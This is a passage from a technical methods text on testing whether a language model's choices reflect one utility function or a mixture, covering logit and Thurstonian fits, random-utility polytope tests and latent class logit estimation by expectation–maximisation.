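where a positive $\beta$ means aversion to risk. All twelve models came out risk-averse, with $\beta$ ranging from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3. Consider a safe portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and a risky one with 12% and 30%. The two are equally good at $\beta = 7/919 \approx 0.0076$, so the formula predicts that Qwen will prefer the risky portfolio and Ministral the safe one.

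However, the estimates depend heavily on presentation. When Buchanan and Foster laid out the same information more compactly, Ministral's $\beta$ fell to 0.0043, enough to reverse its predicted choice. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, which is almost no risk aversion. One fixed utility per model can't account for this, but it seems unlikely that a more compact layout would give a model a second set of values.

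### How a mixture passes for one utility

The high accuracy of single-utility fits does not rule out several utilities. Suppose a model ranks a parrot above a bicycle above an umbrella on 60% of occasions, has the opposite ranking on the other 40%, and always chooses according to the ranking it has at the time. In a large sample, the parrot beats the bicycle, the bicycle beats the umbrella, and the parrot beats the umbrella, each about 60% of the time. A single utility function correctly predicts the more frequent choice in every pair, even though the model has two opposite rankings. The choices also produce no majority cycles and satisfy strong stochastic transitivity.

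The percentages are more revealing. Under the logit model, a 60% win means a utility gap of $\ln 1.5$. If the parrot is that far above the bicycle, and the bicycle that far above the umbrella, the gap between parrot and umbrella is $2\ln 1.5$, and the parrot should win with probability

$$\frac{1.5^2}{1+1.5^2} = \frac{2.25}{3.25} \approx 69\%.$$

With ten options in a row, the same reasoning predicts that the first will beat the last 97% of the time, while the mixture still gives 60%.

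A Thurstonian model can get much closer, because each option has its own variance. A 60% win requires $z = 0.253$, where $z$ is the difference in means divided by $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}$. Let the standard deviations rise steeply from the best option to the worst, and set each mean to $\mu_i = -0.253\,\sigma_i$. If $q$ is the better option's standard deviation divided by the worse option's, then

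$$z = 0.253\,\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{1+q^2}},$$

which approaches 0.253 for every pair as $q$ approaches zero. In other words, the noise in the worse option swamps everything else, so it loses by about the same margin to every option above it. Standard deviations of 1, 10 and 100 are already enough to come within about a percentage point.

| Pair | Two opposed classes | Logit fitted to the first two pairs | Logit fitted to all three | Thurstonian with steep variances |
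|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrot over bicycle | 60% | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| Bicycle over umbrella | 60% | 60% | 57% | 59% |
| Parrot over umbrella | 60% | 69% | 63% | 60% |

The fit can never be exact, because that would require $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}+\sqrt{\sigma_2^2+\sigma_3^2}$ to equal $\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_3^2}$, and the first is always larger. With more options, the range of standard deviations also becomes implausibly large. If each is ten times the previous one, ten options need a largest standard deviation a billion times the smallest. An analyst who uses the Thurstonian model should therefore check the fitted variances as well as the accuracy, since a few very large variances may be a sign of disagreement between classes.

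The published accuracies rule out a model split 60:40 on every pair. With 20 answers per pair, the option with a true 60% share comes out ahead about 81% of the time (counting a tie as half), and with ten answers about 73%, so such a model could not have produced Autenrieth's 92.79%. The accuracies don't rule out a 90:10 split, because even ten answers would then nearly always identify the option with the larger share, and a single utility would score close to 100%. A single utility would also score close to 100% if there were two classes that agreed on most pairs and conflicted on a few.

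Adaptive sampling makes such mixtures harder to find. The logit model and the mixture differ most on pairs that are far apart in fitted utility, but after the initial random set, the procedure of Mazeika and colleagues concentrates on pairs that are close together. An optional last step fills in untested pairs with the fitted model's confident predictions and then refits the model. Anyone testing for several utilities should omit this step because it adds data that assume a single utility. Using fewer options and asking about every pair is safer, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) did with 50 outcomes and 20 answers per pair in each of five deployment contexts.

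### Better measures of fit

Log-likelihood takes into account the predicted percentages, which accuracy ignores. If the AI chooses the parrot over the umbrella 60% of the time, predicting 69% gives an average log-likelihood of −0.692 per answer, compared with −0.693 for a coin flip and −0.673 for the best possible prediction, 60%. So a fitted utility can predict the more frequent choice correctly even when its probabilities are hardly better than guessing.

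The natural comparison is the saturated model, which gives every pair its own free probability and so reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. Twice the gap in log-likelihood between the two is the deviance:

$$G^2 = 2\sum_{i<j} n_{ij}\left[\hat p_{ij}\ln\frac{\hat p_{ij}}{p_{ij}} + (1-\hat p_{ij})\ln\frac{1-\hat p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}\right].$$

Here $n_{ij}$ is the number of answers for a pair, $\hat p_{ij}$ the observed frequency and $p_{ij}$ the fitted probability. If the single utility is correct and each pair has enough answers, $G^2$ should be close to its degrees of freedom, the number of pairs minus the number of free parameters. For 50 options the logit has 1,225 − 49 = 1,176 degrees of freedom. The Thurstonian model has 1,127, and its degrees of freedom are positive only with five or more options. Language models answer many questions the same way nearly every time, which makes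 the usual chi-square table unreliable. The analyst can instead simulate data from the fitted model to see how large $G^2$ gets by chance.

This test needs a lot of data. With three options and the 60:40 mixture, it takes about 800 answers per pair to have a 90% chance of rejecting the logit at the 5% level. With ten options and 20 answers per pair, the expected $G^2$ is roughly 45 on 36 degrees of freedom, below the critical value of 51. But the fitted logit's errors follow a pattern, with too small a predicted margin for neighbouring options and too large a margin for distant ones. A test with one extra parameter for that pattern would detect the mixture most of the time with the same ten-option data.

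Repeat-to-repeat agreement shows how much accuracy is possible. If every pair has a true split of 60:40, two separate batches of 20 answers will agree on the winner only about 70% of the time. A correct utility function will match either batch about 81% of the time, because its predictions have no sampling error. An accuracy of 81% would then be the best a single utility could achieve, and the remaining 19% would be no reason to add a second one. Agreement can't reveal the opposed classes, since they reach the same ceiling, but it does stop an analyst from mistaking noise for a missing utility.

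Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and that a single utility function fit their choices better. More decisive choices raise the highest accuracy a utility function can reach, so accuracy can rise with scale even if the number of utilities stays the same. Some of the improvement may well be a real gain in coherence, but accuracy alone can't show how much.

### When a formula fails

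A poor fit may also come from assuming too much about the utility function. Mazeika and colleagues let each outcome have any utility. Studies of risk usually calculate a gamble's utility from its prizes and probabilities, which is a much stronger assumption. Someone who always takes the gamble with the largest top prize, however unlikely, ranks gambles consistently. A single utility function can therefore represent that person's choices, but standard formulas for expected utility would fit them badly.

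In Buchanan and Foster's study, Claude 4.6 Sonnet showed no cycles in the transitivity test, yet their risk formula fitted it worst of the five proprietary models, with a pseudo-R² of 0.43 (a measure of improvement over guessing, where 1 is perfect). Across the open models, the formula explained 89 to 98% of the variation on the widely spaced pairs they had chosen for estimation, but 48 to 71% on random pairs. By contrast, when they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow the formula with $\beta = 0.0045$, they recovered 0.0046 from new pairs and explained 99% of the variation. The method works when the formula is true, so the weaker fits elsewhere are probably due to faults in the formula.

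In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) fitted prospect theory to seven models' choices between lotteries. Prospect theory is a psychological account in which people feel losses more strongly than gains and misjudge probabilities. They called a fit reliable if its average prediction error was at most 20 percentage points and its pseudo-R² was at least 0.10. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (33 points and 0.09) and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct (26 points and 0.07) failed both criteria. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that such failures may reflect unstable or inconsistent decisions. The failures could equally come from a stable rule that prospect theory doesn't describe, or from the assumed noise, because the fitted formula has no separate parameter for how sharply choices respond to utility.

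The pseudo-R² threshold is also flawed because it compares the fit with a coin flip rather than with the saturated model. If a model picks the same option 70% of the time on every question, even a perfect fit scores only about 0.12. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.116, although the fitted utility's predictions were off by less than 5 percentage points on average. The score was probably low because the model's choices were close to even, and a slightly less decisive model would have failed the test even with an excellent fit.

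Trying more formulas helps, but only to a limited extent. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) fitted nearly all the standard families of utility functions to choices between random lotteries. The best formula for each model predicted between 60% of held-out choices (for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model) and 94% (for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model that failed the prospect theory test). The two studies used different questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but it would have been premature to conclude from the prospect theory test that Llama's choices were inconsistent.

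They note that accuracy can't approach 100% when choices are probabilistic. The highest achievable accuracy depends on how often the model gives the same answer when a question is repeated, so the 60% could result from a wrong formula, several utilities or a single very noisy one. Fitting an unrestricted utility function to questions like these wouldn't distinguish between those explanations, because when each lottery appears in only one question, some assignment of utilities fits every choice, just as it does within a single prompt. Choices can count against a single utility only if the same lotteries recur in many different pairs.

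## Testing whether any mixture of preference orderings fits

A single utility function may fit badly for a reason that no number of additional utility functions would fix, such as an effect of the menu itself. Psychologists and economists have therefore developed tests of whether any mixture of preference orderings, whatever its classes and weights, could produce a given set of choice frequencies.

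### The solid that mixtures fill

A random draw of utilities affects a choice only through the order in which it ranks the options. If ties never occur, a random utility model therefore amounts to a probability distribution over strict orderings. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, write the probability of choosing $x$ from a menu $D$ as

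$$p(x,D) = \sum_{\pi} v(\pi)\,\mathbf{1}\{x \text{ ranks highest in } D \text{ under } \pi\},$$

where $v(\pi)$ is the probability of drawing the ordering $\pi$. The logit and Thurstonian models are special cases, and so is a mixture of logits with any number of latent classes.

For three options, a, b and c, the three pair probabilities are the coordinates of a point in a cube. At each of the cube's eight corners, the system always makes the same choice from each pair. Six corners correspond to orderings and two to cycles. A mixture is a weighted average of the six ordering corners, so the possible mixtures fill the solid that has those six as its corners. Mathematicians call a flat-sided solid like this, in any number of dimensions, a polytope.

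The faces that cut off the two cycles are the triangle inequalities. For any three options, in any order,

$$P_{ab} + P_{bc} - P_{ac} \le 1.$$

Suppose a beats b 80% of the time and b beats c 80% of the time. Then at least 60% of the draws must rank a above b and b above c, and therefore a above c. If a beats c exactly 60% of the time, a mixture of 60% abc, 20% bca and 20% cab fits exactly. If a beats c only half the time, the left-hand side is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = 1.1, and no mixture of orderings can produce these choices.

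This is a demanding test. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, calculated that the polytope fills 67% of the space of possible pair probabilities for three options, 25% for four and 5% for five. With up to five options, a mixture exists whenever the triangle inequalities hold. With more options, a complete test requires additional inequalities, for a total of 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. With 50 options, an analyst can still check all 39,200 triangle inequalities, but satisfying them does not guarantee that a mixture exists.

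### What larger menus add

Menus of three or more options give further conditions. For every menu $D$ and every option $x$ in it, a random utility model implies

$$\sum_{E \supseteq D} (-1)^{|E \setminus D|}\, p(x,E) \ge 0.$$

The sum runs over all menus $E$ that contain $D$, with a plus sign if $E$ has an even number of extra options and a minus sign if it has an odd number. It equals the probability that $x$ ranks above everything else in $D$ and below everything outside it, and a probability can't be negative. For option a among three options, there are four conditions:

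| Menu $D$ | Expression that must not be negative | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | $p(a,abc)$ | a ranks first |
| a, b | $p(a,ab) - p(a,abc)$ | The ordering is cab |
| a, c | $p(a,ac) - p(a,abc)$ | The ordering is bac |
| a alone | $1 - p(a,ab) - p(a,ac) + p(a,abc)$ | a ranks last |

Block and Marschak showed around 1960 that every random utility model meets these conditions. In 1978 Falmagne proved the converse, that if the choice probabilities from all menus meet the conditions, some random utility model produces them. *A Representation Theorem for Finite Best-Worst Random Utility Models* (Colonius, 2020) builds up the expressions step by step and extends Falmagne's theorem to choices of both the best and the worst option on each menu.

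The middle rows of the table express a rule called regularity: adding an option to a menu can never raise the probability of choosing one that was already there. A draw that ranks a highest among three options also ranks it above b, so a can't be chosen more often from all three than from a and b alone. The failing pair probabilities above would force a violation of this rule. When all three options are on offer, regularity limits a to 50% of the choices (its share against c), b to 20% (its share against a) and c to 20% (its share against b). These limits add up to only 90%, and the three shares must total 100%, so at least one option must exceed its limit.

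Regularity also helps to interpret Buchanan and Foster's finding that adding an inferior option can change a language model's odds of picking one existing option over another. Such a change refutes the simple logit, which keeps those odds fixed, but a mixture may still fit. Suppose the model picks A over B 60% of the time. After the analyst adds C, the shares are 58% for A, 34% for B and 8% for C. The odds of A over B have moved from 1.5 to 1.7, but neither option's share has risen, so a mixture can explain the change if most draws that rank C first also rank B above A. If the shares are instead 66%, 34% and 0%, A's share has risen, which violates regularity, so no random utility model fits.

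If the language model never picks the inferior option that was added, any change in the odds between the original two refutes every random utility model. Even if it sometimes does, a large change is hard to reconcile with these models. For even odds to become 15 to 1 without either original option's share rising, the added option would have to take at least 47% of the choices. The analyst should therefore report the shares as well as the odds. A 90% chance of detecting a rise in share from 60% to 66% at the 5% significance level requires about 1,100 answers per menu.

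People break regularity too. In the asymmetric dominance effect, adding a decoy that is worse than one option in every respect, but not worse than its competitor, makes people choose the first option more often. In *Testing the Random Utility Hypothesis Directly*, McCausland, Davis-Stober and colleagues cite a review that found the effect highly robust. They describe random utility as a consistency principle, under which the distribution of orderings must not depend on the menu. For a language model, a longer menu is also a longer prompt, so the model may not draw from the same distribution.

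### What a pass leaves open

Choices that satisfy every triangle inequality may still come from a chooser who is never transitive. Birnbaum imagines a person who always answers in a cycle, 66% of the time in one direction and 34% in the other. The pair probabilities are 0.66, 0.66 and 0.34, so the inequality gives 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, just under the limit of 1. Offering all three options at once would be a stricter test. Each option loses to one of the others 66% of the time, so under any mixture of orderings it can be chosen from the full menu at most 34% of the time. Since the three shares add up to 100%, each must lie between 32% and 34%. Someone with cyclical preferences has no best option among the three and could choose in quite different proportions.

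A pass also doesn't always identify the mixture. With three options and data from every menu, it does, because the middle rows of the table give the weight of each ordering directly. With four options, different mixtures can produce the same choice frequencies, as the mathematician Peter Fishburn showed in 1998. Suppose half of the draws are abcd and half are badc. From any menu that contains both a and b, each of them is chosen half the time. If only one of them is present, it is always chosen, and if the menu contains only c and d, each is chosen half the time. A mixture of half abdc and half bacd gives the same frequencies from every menu. An equal mixture of all four orderings does too, so the data don't determine whether there are two orderings or four.

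Suppose a is a parrot, b a bicycle, c tea and d coffee. In the first mixture, preferring the parrot to the bicycle goes with preferring tea to coffee, and in the second it goes with preferring coffee to tea. An analyst can tell the mixtures apart by asking the model about both pairs in the same context, as long as the model keeps one ordering throughout that context.

Using lotteries as the options is another way to identify the mixture. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (Lin, 2026) explains that choice frequencies identify the mixture if every draw follows expected utility, which values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its prizes' utilities. For example, the system could choose between an even chance of a parrot or tea and an even chance of a bicycle or coffee. In the first mixture, both preferences in a draw favour the same lottery, so every draw favours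 one lottery strongly. In the second, they favour different lotteries, so every draw is close to indifferent if the two preferences are about equally strong. A small improvement to one lottery would then change many choices in the second mixture and few in the first.

Whether the mixture is unique depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about each draw. Lin shows that it is still unique if draws may also include an aversion to disappointment. Under weighted expected utility, another generalisation, it is unique with three prizes but not with four or more. The standard formulas for risky choice often fit language models poorly, so if an analyst assumes one of them and recovers a unique mixture, the uniqueness may result from a false assumption.

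### Allowing for sampling error

Observed frequencies can fall outside the polytope by chance, so the analyst needs to know how far outside is too far for chance to explain. The usual test, which the economists Kitamura and Stoye published in 2018, finds the mixture whose choice probabilities are closest to the observed frequencies and measures the distance between them. It then uses resampled data to estimate how large a distance chance would produce if some mixture were true. An ordinary chi-square table doesn't work because the distribution of the distance depends on whether the true choice probabilities lie well inside the polytope or near a face or corner.

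Kitamura and Stoye designed the test for shoppers who face different prices. They cut each budget line into patches wherever it crosses another, and treat a shopper's choice as a choice of patch. *Random Utility Models in the Consumption-Budget Setting* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) works through a case with two goods and two crossing budgets, where there are four ways to choose one patch from each budget. One of the four is contradictory, because under each budget the shopper passes up what they chose under the other, even though it costs less. The other three are the rational types, and the test checks whether a mixture of them fits the observed choices. When the options come in menus, preference orderings replace these types.

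A rejection in this form gives little information about why the choices failed the test. *A dual approach to nonparametric characterization for random utility models* (Koida and Shirai, 2024) restates the condition for budgets as a list of inequalities. The inequalities that fail show which groups of budgets must produce cyclical choices. The list also gives the largest share of choice patterns that could be rational.

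The main obstacle to using the test has been computation. With 13 options there are 6.2 billion orderings, and resampling means repeating the calculation thousands of times. Earlier programs avoided listing every ordering by starting with a few, finding the best mixture of those, searching for the one ordering that would improve it most, and repeating. But that search is slow. Chang and colleagues turned it into a shortest-path problem on a network whose nodes are sets of options. Each route starts from the empty set and adds one option at a time, from worst to best, so each route is an ordering. For 18 options, the network has 262,144 nodes, compared with 6.4 quadrillion orderings. On data from people choosing among 25 options, their method cut the computing time from 57 hours to 25 minutes.

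They also developed a method that works directly with the Block–Marschak inequalities, and used it to test two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The prompt told the model that it was buying an Apple Watch for itself and asked it to reply with only the number of its choice. The experiment used 18 watches and 8,807 menus, including every pair, every set of three and 3% of the larger sets. Each model chose from each menu 2,000 times, with the watches in a new random order each time. The test took about two minutes per language model and rejected every random utility model for both, with p-values of 0.000.

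The departures are also not small. The distance from the polytope was 13.4 for GPT-6 Luna and 7.2 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If spread evenly over all the menus, these distances are equivalent to moving about 10% of GPT-6 Luna's choices in each menu from one watch to another, and about 5% of DeepSeek's.

A constant position bias can't explain this result. If a model picks the first item on a fixed share of calls, the random order makes those calls uniform choices among the watches. A mixture of all orderings in equal proportions also produces uniform choices, so a constant bias can't push the frequencies out of the polytope, but a bias that gets stronger or weaker as the list gets longer could. Rerunning the test on the 153 pairs alone would help, because if the pairs passed, the problem would probably be in how the models handle longer lists.

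Whatever its cause, the result doesn't support several utilities over one, because it rules out both a single logit or Thurstonian utility and every mixture of such utilities that stays the same from menu to menu. Adding latent classes to a model of these choices might improve the fit, but some misfit would remain even with unlimited classes.

### One ordering with errors or a random ordering

There is one single-preference account that the polytope doesn't cover. A chooser may have a fixed ordering and make mistakes, with an error rate that can differ from pair to pair but never exceeds one half. The only requirement is then that majority choices follow some ordering, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Neither this account nor the random ordering model contains the other:

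| a over b | b over c | a over c | Fixed ordering with errors | Random ordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 60% | Fits | Fits |
| 80% | 80% | 50% | Fits | Fails |
| 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Fits |
| 80% | 80% | 20% | Fails | Fails |

(The 67% and 33% stand for exactly two thirds and one third.)

Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in *Commentary: "Neural signatures of intransitive preferences"*, compared the two accounts using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability that one model gives to the data divided by the probability that another gives to them. When one model is just the other with inequalities added, this reduces to

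$$\text{Bayes factor} = \frac{\Pr(\text{the inequalities hold, given the data})}{\Pr(\text{the inequalities hold, before any data})}.$$

Each model is compared with an unconstrained model that allows any pair probabilities. The denominator of a model's score is the share of the possible probabilities it covers, so a stricter model scores higher when the data agree with it. With five options and all pair probabilities equally likely beforehand, the fixed ordering model covers 12% of the space and can score at most 8.5. The random ordering model covers about 5% and can score up to about 20.

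The data came from an earlier experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, in which 30 people chose between pairs of lotteries. There were five lotteries, and each person faced each of the ten possible pairs 20 times. Brown and colleagues counted a Bayes factor above 3.16 as strong evidence against the unconstrained model, and assigned each person to the best model that reached this level. The best model was a random ordering for six people, a fixed ordering with errors for eight, and one that allows intransitive preferences for seven. The evidence was too weak to classify the other nine.

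The six and the eight are less clearly separated than these labels suggest, because Brown and colleagues applied the threshold to each model's score against the unconstrained model. Dividing one score by the other compares the two models directly, and only seven of the 14 people pass the same threshold on that comparison. One person assigned to a random ordering scored 13.65 for that model and 8.53 for a fixed ordering, which is the highest score a fixed ordering can get. This person's data fit a fixed ordering almost as well as possible, and the random ordering scored higher only because it is the stricter model.

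This method has particular trouble with very consistent choosers, and language models often answer the same way nearly every time. For five of the 30 people, the fixed ordering scored at or just below its maximum, yet their scores for a random ordering ranged from 0.82 to 13.65. When choices are this consistent, the random-ordering score depends heavily on small differences in error rates. If a beats b and b beats c 95% of the time, a random ordering requires a to beat c at least 90% of the time, so a rate of 88% is evidence against one. Estimating such differences well takes far more than 20 answers per pair. An analyst can easily collect enough answers from a language model, and if each question has a fresh context, the answers are also independent, as the method assumes.

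*(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* reports a similar comparison for the moral preferences of 28 people. Both accounts were consistent with everyone's choices, and the Bayesian comparison favoured random orderings. A version of the fixed ordering account with tight limits on error rates did poorly, so if each person had a fixed ordering, they must often have chosen against it.

Some people's choices fit neither account. *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) reviews an experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky and four replications, and reports strong evidence against the triangle inequalities for about a quarter of the participants. Tversky designed the lotteries to provoke cycles, so this figure probably overstates how common such choices are with ordinary options. Neighbouring lotteries differed only slightly in the chance of winning, so a person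 might ignore that difference and take the larger prize, but go by the chance of winning when the lotteries were further apart. Someone who follows this simple rule can choose in a cycle every time without any change of preference, and no mixture of preference orderings would fit those choices.

McCausland and colleagues used similar lotteries but tested the full set of Block–Marschak conditions. They asked 141 people to choose six times from each of the 26 menus that can be formed from five lotteries. They found strong evidence against random utility for four people. For most of the others, the evidence supported random utility but was moderate at best, because six choices per menu give only a rough estimate of the choice probabilities.

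## Fitting a small number of latent utility classes

A test of random utility allows a mixture of any number of preference orderings, so choices that pass it might still take hundreds of orderings to explain. People who suspect that a language model has several utility functions usually mean two or three. The standard tool for finding a small number of utility functions is the latent class logit, which statisticians, economists and marketing researchers use when each person in a survey makes several choices. It estimates the utilities of each class, how common the class is, and how likely each person (or, here, each context) is to belong to it.

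### Two likelihoods

Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, give the likelihood for people who each answer a series of questions. Put contexts in place of people, and let $P_h(y_{ct})$ be the logit probability that class $h$ gives to answer $t$ in context $c$. The likelihood is then

$$L = \prod_c \sum_h w_h \prod_t P_h(y_{ct}).$$

The inner product runs over all the answers in a context, because one class has to account for all of them. If the model draws a new class for every answer, the sum and the inner product change places:

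$$L = \prod_c \prod_t \sum_h w_h P_h(y_{ct}).$$

Fang and colleagues define Bradley–Terry mixtures in this second way, one comparison at a time, and call them "notoriously difficult to analyze".

Suppose two classes are equally common. One chooses a over b with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.3, and each context contains four wordings of the question. Both likelihoods imply that a is chosen 55% of the time, but they imply different distributions of those choices across contexts.

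| Times a wins, out of four | Class drawn once per context | Class redrawn for each answer | Chance that the context belongs to the first class, if drawn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 22% | 20% | 6% |
| 2 | 21% | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 24% | 30% | 84% |
| 4 | 21% | 9% | 98% |

One utility function with a 55% preference for a would also produce exactly the third column, since choices from a single pair can't reveal redrawn classes.

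Both likelihoods treat the answers as independent once the class is known. Greene and Hensher call this a possibly strong assumption for people who answer a sequence of survey questions, and note that the latent class model does not readily extend to correlated errors. The assumption is even stronger for a language model, because answers that merely follow earlier ones can look like evidence of separate classes.

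### Expectation–maximisation

If the analyst knew which class each context belonged to, they could fit an ordinary logit to each class separately. Because the class labels are unknown, the analyst can use the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between estimating them and refitting the logits.

1. Choose starting weights $w_h$ and starting utilities for each class.
2. In the expectation step, use Bayes' theorem to compute the probability $r_{ch}$ that context $c$ belongs to class $h$:

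$$r_{ch} = \frac{w_h \prod_t P_h(y_{ct})}{\sum_g w_g \prod_t P_g(y_{ct})}.$$

3. In the maximisation step, set each weight $w_h$ to the average of $r_{ch}$ over contexts. Then refit each class's utilities to all the data, with context $c$ counting as a fraction $r_{ch}$ of a context.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the log-likelihood stops rising.

Take a context in which a wins three times out of four. With equal starting weights, the probability that it belongs to the first class is

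$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.7} = \frac{0.0512}{0.0512 + 0.00945} \approx 0.84.$$

The context then counts as 0.84 of a context when the algorithm refits the first class and 0.16 when it refits the second.

Now suppose there are four contexts, in which a wins 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Their probabilities of belonging to the first class are 0.98, 0.84, 0.06 and 0.01. The first class's new weight is the average of these, 0.47. Its new probability of choosing a is the weighted number of wins divided by the weighted number of answers, $6.51/7.56 \approx 0.86$. The second class's probability of choosing a falls from 0.30 to 0.18. This round raises the log-likelihood from −9.39 to −8.81. Further rounds converge to equal weights, probabilities of 0.87 and 0.13, and a log-likelihood of −8.76. A single class that chooses a 50% of the time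 has a log-likelihood of −11.09.

With many options, the maximisation step has no closed formula, but its solution has a simple property. The fitted utilities of class $h$ satisfy, for every option $i$,

$$\sum_c r_{ch} \sum_{t:\, i \text{ on offer}} \left[\mathbf{1}\{i \text{ chosen}\} - P_h(i)\right] = 0,$$

so each option's weighted number of wins matches the number that the class predicts. Any program that fits a logit with weighted observations can do this step.

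The log-likelihood can't fall from one round to the next. For any membership probabilities $r_{ch}$ that add up to one in each context, the log-likelihood is at least

$$\sum_c \sum_h r_{ch} \ln \frac{w_h \prod_t P_h(y_{ct})}{r_{ch}},$$

because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms. The expectation step picks the $r_{ch}$ that make the two sides equal, and the maximisation step then pushes the lower bound up, which takes the log-likelihood with it.

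### Starting values, labels and tiny classes

The EM algorithm can stop short of the highest likelihood, even though the likelihood never falls between steps. If both classes start with identical utilities, every context's membership probabilities equal the starting weights, both classes get the same update, and the algorithm stays at the single-utility solution. Other starting points can lead to other local peaks. Greene and Hensher found good starting values crucial, and Zhao and Xia (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders*, point out that for most EM algorithms it is unclear whether the estimates approach the true values as the data grow.

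The usual remedy is to run the algorithm from many random starts, perhaps a hundred, and keep the best result. The analyst should also report how many starts reached it and describe the next-best solutions. If two solutions have nearly the same log-likelihood but describe different classes, the data don't favour either description. With two classes, the analyst can also fix the first class's weight at 0.05, 0.10 and so on, refit everything else each time, and plot the log-likelihood. If the curve is flat, the estimated weight is unreliable.

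Swapping the names of two classes does not change the likelihood. This is harmless within one fit but causes errors when an analyst compares fits by label, for example across resampled data sets. If one run returns weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and the next returns the same classes in the opposite order, averaging by label gives two classes of equal size, with blended utilities that appear in neither run. The analyst first has to match the classes by the similarity of their utilities.

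Very small classes are a more serious problem. In an experiment with 200 contexts of 24 answers each, a class with a weight of 2% rests on about four contexts, or 96 answers, which is far too few to estimate 49 utilities. An option that wins all its comparisons within such a class gets an infinite utility. This happens in larger classes too, because language models are often so decisive. A mild penalty on extreme utilities keeps the estimates finite, but the analyst must apply the same penalty to the single-utility fit or the comparison between them is unfair. If a class's weight shrinks to zero, its utilities mean nothing at all, and the model should be refitted with one class fewer. (How to choose the number of classes is a separate problem, because the ordinary likelihood-ratio test doesn't apply to it.)

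### Reading the classes

Two classes can rank options identically and differ only in how noisy their choices are. If one gives a parrot a utility of 1 and a bicycle 0, and the other gives them 3 and 0, the first picks the parrot 73% of the time and the second 95%. A class whose utilities are all close to zero chooses almost at random. Before concluding that two classes have different utility functions, an analyst should check whether they rank options differently or trade them off at different rates.

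Greene and Hensher found real disagreement among 274 drivers in New Zealand. They asked each driver to choose 16 times among three hypothetical roads, which differed in number of lanes, travel time, cost and the share of the trip spent with another vehicle close behind. Greene and Hensher preferred a model with three classes to models with two, four or five. Its log-likelihood was −3,532.9, compared with −4,095.2 for a single logit.

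Dividing one coefficient by another within a class cancels the effect of noise, so these ratios can be compared between classes. They imply that the 27% of drivers in one class would pay about NZ$4.20 for a ten-percentage-point cut in the share of time they spend being tailgated. Drivers in the 32% class would pay about 60 cents, and those in the 41% class about 16 cents. Drivers in the 32% class strongly prefer four-lane roads for reasons the listed attributes don't explain, while those in the 41% class slightly prefer two lanes and care most about cost.

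Class membership can also depend on things the analyst observes. Greene and Hensher replace the fixed weights with a second logit,

$$w_{ch} = \frac{e^{z_c'\theta_h}}{\sum_g e^{z_c'\theta_g}},$$

where $z_c$ lists characteristics of the person or context and one class has its coefficients $\theta$ fixed at zero. For a language model, $z_c$ could record the prompt template or the language of the conversation. With two classes and a coefficient of 1.5 on one template, that template raises the first class's share from 50% to 82%.

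If the template almost fully determines class membership, the classes are utilities conditional on the template, and fitting a separate utility function to each template would work as well. If each template still contains a sizeable share of both classes, some unrecorded feature divides the contexts. Features that change within a context, such as which option comes first, belong in the utilities (here, as a bonus for the first position) rather than in the membership equation, because the class stays fixed throughout a context.

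### When the data determine the classes

If two different mixtures imply the same data, even a perfect search can't determine which is correct. The clearest results on this problem are for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the logit to full rankings. The chooser picks a first option from the whole set by the logit rule, then a second from those that remain, and so on. A ranking therefore contains several choices known to come from the same class.

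Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, proved three results for $k$ classes and $m$ options, ignoring the names of the classes:

- If $m \le 2k-1$, the mixture is not identifiable.
- Two classes are identifiable whenever $m \ge 4$.
- If $m \ge 6$ and $k \le \lfloor (m-2)/2 \rfloor!$, the mixture is generically identifiable, which means that the ambiguous parameter values make up a set of zero volume.

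The brackets in the last condition mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial, so the condition allows up to $3! = 6$ classes with eight options and up to $4! = 24$ with ten.

| Classes | Ambiguous mixtures exist with | Almost every mixture is recoverable with |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 options or fewer | 4 or more (every mixture) |
| 3 | 5 or fewer | 8 or more |
| 4 | 7 or fewer | 8 or more |
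| 5 | 9 or fewer | 8 or more |

Five classes with eight or nine options fall in both columns, so exceptional mixtures are ambiguous, but one drawn at random would not be. For three classes with six or seven options, neither general result shows whether mixtures are ambiguous.

The proof of the first result uses mixtures in which every class is indifferent among all the options except one. Only that option's position in the ranking is then informative. It has $m$ possible positions, and only $m-1$ of their frequencies are free, since they sum to one. The mixture has $2k-1$ unknowns: that option's strength in each of the $k$ classes, plus $k-1$ free weights. If $m \le 2k-1$, there are more unknowns than free frequencies to determine them.

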